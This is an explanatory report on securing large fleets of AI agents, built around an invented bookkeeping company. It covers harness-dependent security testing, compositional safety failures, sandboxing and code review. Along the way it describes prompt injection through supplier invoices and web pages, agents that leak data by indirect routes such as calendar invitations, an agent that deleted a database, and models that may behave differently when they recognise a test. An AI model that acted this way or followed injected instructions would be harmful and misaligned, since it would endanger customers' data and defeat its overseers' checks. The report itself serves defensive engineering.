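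Permissions are easy to overlook because a template often contains only the name of a role, such as "ledger editor". If an administrator lets ledger editors approve payments, perhaps to help a human colleague, every agent with that role can approve them too. The template has not changed, so nobody reviews the new permission. Listing the exact permissions in the template makes such a change visible, but only if software compares the list with the permissions in force.

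Sub-agents can combine all of these problems. A reviewer may approve a parent template that starts sub-agents from a second template, and the second template's owner may later add a new tool to it. The parent may also write a sub-agent's prompt during the task, so no one can review it beforehand. The company can at least require every sub-agent to come from an approved template, pass through the same gate and hold no permission that its parent lacks.

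Even if every part is safe and matches the template, an agent can still take an unsafe sequence of actions. SC Media reported that Hanson blamed the database deletion on controls that governed each step but not the whole process. Emily Choi-Greene, who runs the security company ClearlyAI, recommended assuming that someone will eventually manipulate the model, and limiting the damage by giving each agent a narrow task and few tools. Template review suits that approach well because it can establish that the reconciliation agent has no payment tool, though it cannot predict what an agent with one would do.

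The most practical addition to the container procedure is to extend the start-up gate to the rest of the agent. Before the first model call, the harness can compute digests of the prompt, tool descriptions, permissions and starting memory that the agent has actually loaded, and compare them with the approved version. At 10,000 agents a day, this is a trivial amount of computing, and it covers every agent. It still describes the agent only at the start, so each part also needs a check for later changes:

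| Part | Fix in the template | Check at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Digest, signature and maximum age of the last scan | Refuse any other image, and repeat the check when a saved sandbox wakes |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Record which version answers, and retest if the provider changes it |
| Prompt | Full text of the standing instructions | Compare the loaded text with the approved text, and treat documents as untrusted |
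| Memory | Approved starting contents and rules on who may add to them | Check new entries before other agents can read them |
| Remote tools | Address, description and the data each tool may receive | Compare the description at each connection, and filter what the agent sends and receives |
| Permissions | Exact list of permitted actions | Compare the list with the permissions in force, at the start and before risky actions |
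| Sub-agents | Templates the agent may use and the maximum number of copies | Send each one through the same gate, with no more permissions than its parent |

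## Evaluating agents whose parts are chosen at run time

A start-up gate compares each agent with an approved version of its template. If the orchestrator chooses an agent's tools or model to suit the task, there may be no approved version to compare it with. Suppose the invented company drops the fixed tool lists from its templates and lets the orchestrator give each agent five tools from a catalogue of 20. Even if the company has reviewed every tool and the model did well in its developer's security tests, those results are weak evidence about the agent a particular customer gets, because that combination of model and tools may never have run before.

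### The four layers of an agent

In a March response to NIST's questions about agent security, Anthropic (2026) described an agent as four layers: the model, the tools it can call, the harness, and the environment that sets hard limits on files and network access. Suppose the model follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice. An agent with stored credentials and open internet access can then leak a customer's bank records, while one that can only read the ledger, in a sandbox that blocks outside connections, can do little harm. A test of the model alone would give both agents the same score.

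Most security evaluation focuses on the model, according to Anthropic. Existing benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, against synthetic attacks and in environments that look nothing like real deployments.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, divides the agent slightly differently, into the model, system guardrails, the harness and tools, and counts the sandbox among the guardrails. It also separates deterministic controls from probabilistic ones, which is useful for planning tests. A few attempts can check a deterministic control, such as a network rule that should block an address every time. Measuring how often a probabilistic control fails takes many runs, because a model that ignores a hidden instruction 99 times may obey it the next time.

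Both documents are from companies that develop models, which have some interest in directing attention to the layers their customers control. The measurements below come mostly from other groups and support the main point.

### The same model in different harnesses

The most striking example concerns capability, not security. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports two scores from the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

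The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but that does not explain the gap. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% when both used the maximum setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% when both used the low setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect in July for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

People easily mix up scores from different harnesses. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

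These scores don't measure how well a model resists attack, but security results also vary with the harness. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that the share of successful attacks on the same model could differ more than fourfold between harnesses. The ranking of models also changed, with GLM-5.2 doing best in one harness and MiniMax M3 in two others. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 for safety in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness. The effect was smaller in *ClawSafety* (2026), where attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded between 40.0% and 48.6% of the time, depending on the harness.

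Some evidence suggests that the model matters more than the harness. *Trojan Horse* (2026) tested coding agents on tampered code repositories and found that swapping the model inside a fixed harness changed the attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points. It concluded that developers should choose a safe model before they choose a harness. *SkillHarm* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. It moved Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 from their makers' harnesses into a third one, OpenCode. In one of two settings, attacks on Opus succeeded much more often in OpenCode than in Claude Code, so the original harness had supplied part of its protection. Opus still resisted attacks better than GPT-5.4 in OpenCode.

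Choosing a safer model is therefore sensible, but the company also has to test it in its own harness, using the route an attacker would take. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, found that a model can resist a malicious request from its user and still follow an unsafe instruction in a web page. For the bookkeeping agents, testing with hostile supplier documents would be more informative than testing with a rude customer.

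### How much a clean test proves

The number of ways to choose 5 tools from 20 is

20! / (5! × 15!) = 15,504

Running each set once is practical because it takes about a day and a half at the company's normal volume. Running each set 300 times would take 4.65 million runs, more than the company's agents complete in a year. These totals don't include runs with different models, prompts or memories.

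Even 300 runs of one set prove less than it may seem. Suppose all n of them pass and the runs are independent. Setting the result of the auditor's sampling formula to 95% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same formula for robot trials. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The last column shows what each bound would still allow if it applied to all 10,000 daily runs.

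| Independent runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The company would need three days of its total output to show that one set of tools fails at most once in 10,000 runs. A single failure noticeably raises the upper bound on the failure rate, to about 1.6% for one failure in 300 runs.

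The formula also assumes that testers fixed the number of runs in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for testers who watch the results as they arrive. The rule bounds the probability that the next run will reveal a failure nobody has seen, and testers can stop once this bound falls below a chosen threshold. In the simplest version, the test inputs must still be independent draws from the same source.

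### When test runs share a cause

The assumption that runs are independent is often the weakest. Suppose the company ran the agent 30 times on each of 10 invoices, and the invoice alone determines whether the agent fails. The 300 runs then provide only 10 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

The dependence is usually only partial. For a rough correction, survey statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per invoice and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same invoice. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, which gives a bound of 6.6%. Using more invoices would tighten the bound much more than repeating the same ten.

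Published results raise the same difficulty. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, and Google's counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader cannot simply enter these numbers as n in the formula. If a developer reports 0% without a denominator, the figure may have been rounded down from a nonzero failure rate.

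A shared cause also affects what a failure rate means in production. At 10,000 runs a day, an average failure rate of 1% could mean 100 failures every day, or none for 99 days and 10,000 on the next, when a remote tool that every agent uses starts returning hostile instructions. A 300-run test on a randomly chosen day would have a 99% chance of missing the problem in the second case. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, Mallah (2026) makes a similar point about agents that share a model. If they fail together, the total risk may be orders of magnitude larger than the risk from each agent suggests.

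Attackers violate the assumptions more seriously, because they choose their inputs. A low failure rate on ordinary invoices gives almost no information about an invoice that an attacker has spent a week refining. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical certificates for agents on multi-step tasks, warns against treating the certificates as unconditional safety claims. The certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

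### Safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Mallah argues that certifying components separately and trusting every combination of them gives a false sense of security. If certification ignores how the components interact, a system can pass even though its agents cause harm as a group while each one complies. Certifying the 20 tools, the model and the harness separately would still take much less work than evaluating their combinations.

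Two proofs support the logic of this argument. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers a forbidden result that requires two capabilities at once, such as reading payroll files and sending data outside the company. Two agents that each have one of these capabilities cannot reach it alone but can reach it together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input in isolation but unsafe as a system. Both proofs show that such cases exist, but neither estimates how common they are.

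Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, searched a public registry of skill packs for pairs of skills that seem safe separately but are risky together. Of 1,520 skills, 651 had no forbidden combination of capabilities on their own. A scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills as forbidden combinations, but people who audited a sample of the flagged pairs judged only about 18% to be real risks. From the audit, Wang and colleagues project that about 4% of all the pairs are risky, or some 8,600 pairs that a skill-by-skill review would miss.

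A risky pair of skills makes harm possible, but the model still has to act. In the same study, researchers directly asked three Claude models to carry out one kind of harmful task. One model began it in all 39 trials, another stopped partway and the third refused. Compliance was highest in a control with no skills installed, so the model's tendency to comply mattered more than which pair was installed.

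Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested combinations of updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. In one simple example, one update adds Bob to a group that may see certain bank accounts, and another adds a new account to those the group may see. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to an account that nobody meant him to see.

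Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of updates in which each update was safe and useful alone. Combining the updates led to a safety violation in 22 of 157 pairs on a banking benchmark and 19 of 1,243 pairs on a broader one. In 18 other cases, three updates were unsafe together although every pair among them was safe. The updates contained no attacks, so ordinary maintenance was enough to cause these failures. The company cannot take either benchmark's rate as an estimate for its own agents, because the two rates differ almost tenfold and the experiments used one mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B.

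An agent that tests well alone can also fail when it delegates to sub-agents. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) asked agents questions about a set of files that included forged information. In several setups, a strong orchestrator almost never accepted the forgery when it read the files itself, but errors became much more common when it delegated the reading to a weaker sub-agent. Delegating to a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator added almost no errors, which suggests that the main cause was the weaker reader rather than delegation itself.

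The paper's title slightly overstates its results, since in one setup the combined system made about half as many errors as the weak model alone. Even so, a company that tests its orchestrator with one model and then uses a cheaper model for sub-agents has tested a different system from the one it uses.

Anthropic argues that separate agents can improve security by keeping untrusted content in its own context and limiting the damage from any one compromised agent. In the bookkeeping example, the sub-agent that reads suppliers' invoices could have no access to the ledger or the internet and return only an invoice number, a date and an amount. An instruction hidden in an invoice could then do little, but the sub-agent could still return the wrong amount. Anthropic also warns that a parent agent is likely to trust a sub-agent's output more than raw outside data, so the parent still needs to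 check what it receives.

### Choosing what to test

With 15,504 possible tool sets, the company has to decide which evidence to gather. It has at least five options, and most companies will need more than one.

Many unsafe interactions involve only two tools, so evaluators can test a representative selection of combinations that includes every pair. The 20 tools form 190 pairs, and 21 well-chosen sets of five are enough to include them all. Running each set 300 times takes 6,300 runs, less than a day's volume. Covering every group of three tools requires at least 114 sets.

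Most of the work goes into making the tests realistic. Mallah wants tests to replicate the full production environment, including every tool connection, while Anthropic observes that this takes custom engineering each time and so rarely happens. Testers also have to choose tasks that make the agent use both tools in a pair, because an interaction between them cannot show up if the agent uses only one.

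Running each test in a fresh sandbox can also hide problems. *HarnessSafe* studied attacks that plant something in one session to affect a later one. They succeeded in 25.8% of cases, but in only 2.5% when testers prevented the planted material from persisting. The company therefore needs some tests in which one agent saves a file or memory and another loads it. Testing will still miss any interaction that the chosen sets, tasks and sequences do not include. Mallah adds that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

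The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to bar any agent from having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally all at once. Suppose six of the company's 20 tools read private data, five others bring in outside content, four others send messages, and five do none of these. The rule would then ban 6,970 of the 15,504 possible five-tool sets. It would also block some useful work. An agent that reads a customer's ledger and a supplier's invoice could no longer email the customer freely, although the company might allow a fixed form of reply to an approved address.

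The rule still leaves 8,534 sets, so a short list of approved combinations would reduce the testing much further. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar approach. It argues that an agent that assembles a plan in seconds and immediately carries it out gives its user an improvised, untested prototype, whereas ordinary software that moves money or books travel would first go through weeks of design, testing and staged release. The paper proposes a shared store of workflows that teams of agents build and test, which would spread the cost across many users.

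This position paper reports no experiments and relies on two hypotheses: that automated engineering will make workflows more reliable, and that people's requests are similar enough for reuse. Reuse seems plausible in bookkeeping, where many customers have the same few problems. It may work less well for a personal assistant, which gets more varied requests. Approving pieces individually can also miss problems that arise when they are combined. Geambasu and colleagues concede that if an agent chains several approved workflows, nobody may have tested the chain. Similarly, two agents that each obey the Forum's rule could break it together through a shared folder.

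**Evaluators can test the worst case that the permissions allow.** Anthropic suggests asking how much damage a compromised agent could do, rather than whether someone can compromise it. A tester can take the model's place and deliberately misuse the tools. This avoids much of the counting problem, because every set of five tools comes from the same catalogue of 20. If a tester with all 20 tools cannot reach the payroll server, neither can an agent with any five of them, provided the sandbox has the same limits.

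The test requires skilled people, and its results can be too pessimistic because all 20 tools together may allow harm that no permitted set allows. The company may then restrict tools for no benefit. The test can also miss harmful uses of legitimate access if the tester tries only the obvious routes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email that relays a message by editing a calendar invitation. In another example, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters.

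Sampling production runs shows reviewers the combinations that the orchestrator actually chooses and the documents that customers actually send. Reviewing 300 random runs a day at ten minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time, unless software did most of the reviewing. Reviewers need to see the whole run, because a theft may be visible only in the sequence of actions. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a theft in which each action looks valid in isolation: an agent reads a hostile web page, opens a local file with one tool and sends the contents out with another.

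Sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and only if the logs are kept after the agent shuts down. It also often misses rare combinations. If a tool set appears in one run in 1,000, a sample of 300 runs has a 26% chance of including it. Sampling more of the runs that use rare tool sets would help.

**Re-test when something changes.** The company should write down in advance which changes make an old result invalid. A reasonable list would be:

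| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a cheaper model for sub-agents | Behaviour in every approved combination that uses the model |
| Change to the harness or its settings | Behaviour in all approved combinations |
| New tool, or a changed description of an existing one | Every pair that includes the tool |
| New permission or network route | The worst case |
| New shared memory or standing instructions | Combinations with the existing tools, prompts and memory |
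| Failure or near miss in production | The combination that failed, and others with the same suspect part |
| A fixed date | Remote tools and models that can change without notice |

If an agent has 20 tools, adding one more creates 4,845 new sets of five, but only 20 new pairs. Other updates can be harder to contain. If an agent has 20 entries each for memory, instructions and tools, one more entry creates 440 new combinations across the three. Zhang and colleagues propose a map of known interactions, so that an update triggers checks only on the parts near it on the map. A language model helps choose which interactions to include, and it may leave out a dangerous one.

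The main weakness is that the company cannot see some changes, such as the break-in at the firm that converts its invoices. The fixed date is there for this reason, but it only limits how long such a change goes unnoticed. *agent-risk* (2026) offers a statistical method for assessing changes to agents, but its proofs about how many runs are needed also assume that the runs are independent.

Frequent revisions increase the number of test runs needed. If the company revised all 12 templates every week and required 30,000 clean runs for each, it would need 360,000 test runs a week to support 70,000 production runs. With 300 runs per revision, it would need only 3,600 a week, but a template that passed them all could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

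## Reviewing code that is written and run on demand

The invented company's agents write both lasting and short-lived code. A fix to the program that imports invoices goes to the developers as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before merging it into the shared codebase. The fix can wait for review because it isn't used until it is merged. There was no time to review the forty-line script that matched payments to invoices, because the agent ran it seconds after writing it. By the end of a ten-minute review, the orchestrator would already have deleted both the script and the agent.

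### When changes outnumber reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

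The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. As a result, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

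Even so, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate stayed fairly flat, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share of reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change.

Flat revert rates are decent evidence that the extra code did not keep causing problems that people noticed quickly. They are very weak evidence about security, because insecure code usually works normally until someone attacks it. Suppose a change to the invoice importer lets one customer read another's invoices by altering a number in a web address. Every ordinary test passes, and nobody complains or reverts the change. The study had no data on security incidents, and its authors acknowledge that reverts miss defects and incidents in general. The merge rate is even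 weaker evidence, since the company had loosened the review required for merging.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the amount of code, not its value or safety.

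A review backlog grows whenever changes arrive faster than they can be reviewed. Suppose the invented company can review 120 changes a day, and the number of daily changes rises from 100 to 209. It used to have room for 20 more, but now it falls behind by 89 each day. After 20 working days, 1,780 changes are waiting, and a new one has to wait almost 15 working days for its turn.

If the company merges the excess anyway, 43% of its changes go unreviewed. If reviewers hurry instead, they have to cut a 30-minute review to 17 minutes. Even if the company sent only 68% of changes to a human, like the one in the study, reviewers would still get 142 a day, 22 more than they can handle. The company therefore has to decide in advance which changes can go without a human reviewer, as He and colleagues also recommend.

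*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, recommends about 3/q clean audits of a type of work before anyone declares that it needs no review, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. This is the earlier formula for clean test runs, rearranged. If the company can accept a flaw in 1% of changes to its help pages, it needs about 300 clean audits, which would take two and a half days of its review capacity. If its auditors notice only half of all flaws, it needs twice as many.

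The same paper shows what can happen if people skip this step. When reviewers were told that a drafter made errors 3% of the time, although the true rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When reviewers were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client.

### How secure AI-written code is

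A long review queue would be less worrying if agents wrote secure code by default. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it was also secure in only 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks. Agents did best on memory errors, where the defence is often a local check that careful programmers include anyway. They almost never prevented leaks of information the software should have withheld, because doing so depends on a policy they had not been given.

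The benchmark deliberately uses places where the original developers made a security mistake, and favours the harder cases, so these percentages don't show how much everyday code is insecure. Human developers might not do much better, since the original developers got every one of these cases wrong the first time.

When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to write secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The invented company should include such a reminder in its templates, though more than half of the tasks still failed with it.

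Results from other studies differ widely, mostly because the studies measure different things. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the best agent solved 57% of tasks, but 79.3% of those working solutions were insecure, so only about 12% of all tasks had a solution that was both working and secure. The newer benchmark's scores are higher, but its tasks are different, so the scores do not establish that agents have improved. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. These files are closer to everyday code, but scanners miss many weaknesses.

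### How automated review works

When an agent submits its change to the invoice importer, the company can run a series of checks before a person looks at it, starting with those that use the fewest resources.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep apply rules that experts wrote for known types of flaw. One common rule traces whether text from an outsider, such as an invoice's file name, can reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command, without passing a safety check.

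A dependency check examines any libraries that the change adds, as an image scan would. A secret check searches for text that looks like a password or access key. Both checks are quick, and neither analyzes what the importer does.

Finally, a model reviews the change. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes the version that Airbnb uses. The model receives the changed lines and can then open files, list folders and search file names for up to 60 turns. It reports each suspected flaw in which its confidence is at least 0.7, with the flaw's location and a proposed fix. A fixed policy or a person can then decide whether to block the change.

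The model is useful because some flaws are omissions. If the importer never checks who owns an invoice, a simple rule has no suspicious line to match. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL's standard security rules on 21 vulnerable changes, and the rules found none of the intended flaws.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

Models do better, but they still miss many flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best, Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the flaws, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. Adding a second model is useful, but an eighth adds very little because the models often miss the same flaws. All eight together missed 23, far more than they would have if their errors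 were independent.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. A developer could fix the reported problem, see the warning disappear and merge the code with the real flaw still in it. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. It blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable changes but identified the actual flaw in only 16. It identified none of the seven flaws for which the evidence lay outside the changed files.

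Airbnb's results on its own code were worse. Three somewhat older models reviewed 40 changes that had introduced confirmed flaws and found 52.5%, 32.5% and 17.5% of the flaws. Airbnb had told the models to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, which may partly explain the low rates. The same models found 61.2%, 71.4% and 36.7% in a different task, where they had broader instructions and searched existing code for 49 known flaws.

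The weakest of the three opened no files for 12 of the 40 changes. Most of these 12 were small, such as a one-line edit or a new setting. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note that small changes often introduce authorisation flaws, so a company short of reviewers could miss such flaws if it let small changes through automatically.

Neither of these studies measured false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that flagged everything would miss nothing. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, examined 6,442 warnings that static analysers, specialised AI detectors and general coding agents had raised in open-source projects. About 92% were false. The rate varied widely between tools, and the lowest was 9% in C and C++ and 32% in Java. Chen and colleagues built their own reviewer, which wrongly blocked four or five of 50 harmless changes, depending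 on the model.

If a reviewer blocks 8% of harmless changes, most of its blocks will be false alarms, because few changes are dangerous. Suppose 1% of the company's 209 daily changes contain a serious flaw and the reviewer catches three-quarters of those. It would block about 18 changes a day, and only one or two of those blocks would be correct. When only about one warning in twelve is correct, developers will soon start ignoring warnings. The reviewer may do better on routine work, since the harmless test cases were all repaired versions of vulnerable changes.

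Asking more agents to confirm a warning may not help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a case in which more than 80 agents, including some told to find fault, unanimously agreed that a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL was real. Running an attack against the code provides much better evidence than another opinion. Instructions hidden in untrusted code can also manipulate the model reviewing it, as the AI Now Institute has demonstrated.

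Automated review is still cheap enough to run on every change. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% of the flaws at an estimated $0.44 and 1.4 minutes per change, so the invented company could review all 209 of its daily changes for about $92. But changes that affect logins, permissions or payments should still get human review even if the automated review finds nothing, and the company's 120 human reviews should go to them first.

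### Why single-use code needs a sandbox

Review is poorly suited to scripts that run once. If one agent in ten writes a script, the company has 1,000 scripts a day, more than eight times what its human reviewers can handle. A model could read them all, but at 1.4 minutes each, review would take almost a quarter of the agent's six minutes, and three of the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested took longer than six minutes per change. A short script would take less time to review than a change to Firefox. The reviewer could still miss a flaw, and there would be no later review to catch it.

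Static analysis and a scan for secrets are fast enough to run first, so the company may as well use them. The main protection has to be the sandbox, because its limits hold even if nobody understands the script. For example, a script with no network connection cannot send bank records to an outside server, whether its code is malicious or faulty.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) describes four failures that the company's AI Red Team kept finding during six months of testing agents. The team attacks systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. The last column shows how the four failures apply to the bookkeeping script.

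| Recurring failure | What it allowed | Setting for the matching script |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who can use the agent | People on the internal network could misuse credentials that belonged to someone else | The agent accepts requests only from the customer's authorised users and receives only that customer's records |
| Tools that run arbitrary code | Anyone who could influence the model's output might be able to run commands | The script runs in its own sandbox, with read-only copies of two files and one output folder from which nothing can run |
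| No limits on outgoing connections | Attackers could send data out or control the machine directly | No network access |
| Secrets in plain text | Testers persuaded agents to reveal stored credentials | No credentials in the sandbox |

NVIDIA gives no counts of these failures, tested mostly agents that people use through chat, and makes one of the sandboxes it recommends. These limitations don't matter much because the failures are so basic. For example, a company can remove its own plaintext passwords without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

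The script needs its own sandbox because the harness has to stay connected to the model and the script doesn't. The harness can fetch the bank records with its own short-lived credential and give the script a copy, along with a file of exchange rates if the script needs them. Strict network limits forced NVIDIA's testers to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could still often extract credentials through the chat window, so secrets need to be kept out of the sandbox even when the network is blocked.

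File limits matter even when an agent has no tool for running commands. An attacker who can write to a harmless-looking file, such as a start-up file or a skill file, may get code to run when another process opens it. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system confine writes to a workspace where nothing can execute.

The company should also limit how long a script can run, perhaps to 30 seconds, and how much memory it can use. These limits stop a script that loops forever or takes all of a machine's memory. They offer little protection against deliberate damage, because a script can do serious harm within them. One agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

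NVIDIA advises avoiding command-line tools where possible and allowing only a short list of commands where they are necessary. Such a list gives limited protection against single-use scripts, because an agent that is allowed to run Python can do anything Python can do in that environment, so the environment itself has to be one where a script can do no harm.

A sandbox does not make the script correct. If the script matches a payment to the wrong invoice, the agent may enter the mistake in the real ledger through a tool that is authorized to write to it. The harness should therefore restrict and check the script's output as it would a sub-agent's, and confirm that the totals match the bank records before the agent changes anything.

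### When a script must become a reviewed component

A script counts as single-use only if it runs once, for the task that prompted it, inside a sandbox like this one, and disappears afterwards. The company should require a pull request and a full review before any of these things happens:

- **Someone or something else will run it.** This includes another agent, a scheduled job or an employee who finds it handy. Saving the script in memory, a skill pack or a template counts, because a later agent may load it. So does publishing it as an application that customers will open tomorrow.
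- **It needs more access than the sandbox allows.** A script that must hold a credential, connect to the internet or write directly to live records is too risky to run unread, even once.
- **Agents keep writing it.** If 400 of the 833 reconciliation agents each day write their own matching script, the company runs 146,000 slightly different, unreviewed programs a year to do one job. The wording will vary, so the company has to count scripts by purpose, and any threshold is a matter of judgement. Ten a week would be a reasonable start.

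The first condition is easy to break by accident, so the sandbox should enforce it. If the harness copies out only the results and deletes everything else, no agent can leave a script behind for the next one.

Once a script passes review, the company gives it an owner, tests and a version number, and adds it to the template as a tool. Agents then call it instead of writing their own. The review takes one of the day's 120 review places, which is well worthwhile if the tool replaces 146,000 scripts a year. Later edits need a new pull request. If an agent alters the code to handle an unusual invoice, the altered copy is a new single-use script and has to run in the sandbox.

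## Keeping an inventory and issuing identities that expire

Start-up gates, sandboxes and code reviews protect the invented company only from agents that go through them. An employee with a model provider's API key can write a short program that runs an agent on a laptop, and some agents could write and start such a program too. The company therefore needs a reliable record of which agents exist, and should make sure that an agent missing from the record can't do much.

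### Why people can't keep the list by hand

Companies often register a new server by having someone enter its owner and purpose in a list. If each entry took one minute, registering 10,000 agents a day would take 167 hours, or the full-time work of 21 people. Each agent would also have to wait for its entry before starting a six-minute task. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, people will either skip such a step or, once it becomes a bottleneck, run their agents outside the control. The list then includes only the agents the company has least reason to worry about, those whose developers follow the rules.

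People can easily maintain a list of 12 templates, so the company should keep its inventory at two levels. Staff maintain the list of templates. For each one they record a named owner, a purpose, the current version, the tools and permissions it allows, the templates from which it may start sub-agents, and roughly how often they expect it to run. Software records every instance. (FedRAMP's image identifiers divided the work in a similar way for containers.)

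The automatic entry for the sub-agent that matched payments to invoices might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | The reconciliation agent's instance number | Find every agent that one request set off |
| Owner | Head of the reconciliation team | Know whom to ask, and who may stop the agent |
| Task | Customer query 58213 | Judge whether the agent's actions suited its job |
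| Template version | Matching, version 9 | Find every agent that had a known flaw |
| Tools | Bank-record reader, script sandbox | Find every agent that used a compromised tool |
| Permissions | Read one customer's bank records and invoices | Work out what the agent could have reached |
| Start | 10:02:10 | Match the entry to other logs |
| End | 10:07:55 | Detect agents that run too long |

Nobody has to fill in the inventory entries by hand. The owner comes from the template, the parent and task from the request, and the times from the orchestrator. The orchestrator has to write the end time because a crashed agent can't. If an entry still has no end time after 15 minutes, either the agent is still running or a record has gone missing, and someone should find out which.

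Storage is not an obstacle. At two kilobytes an entry, a year's 3.65 million entries would take up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone.

### Comparing records that should agree

An automatic inventory can still be incomplete, and you can't tell from its entries what is missing. *Five Primitives* proposes comparing several sources instead, such as program code, deployment records, network activity and issued credentials. The useful output is a list of where these sources disagree. Some disagreements are harmless, such as an agent that appears in code but was never deployed, but a running program that holds a credential and appears in no code is a much bigger problem.

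The paper offers little evidence that this works in practice. Its two authors work for Aurite AI, which sells a system of the kind they describe and runs it in a few private pilots. They measured no outcomes. They had a tested software library for discovering agents but had not yet connected it to the running system. Still, the argument doesn't depend on their product, and the invented company can try the approach with records it probably already has.

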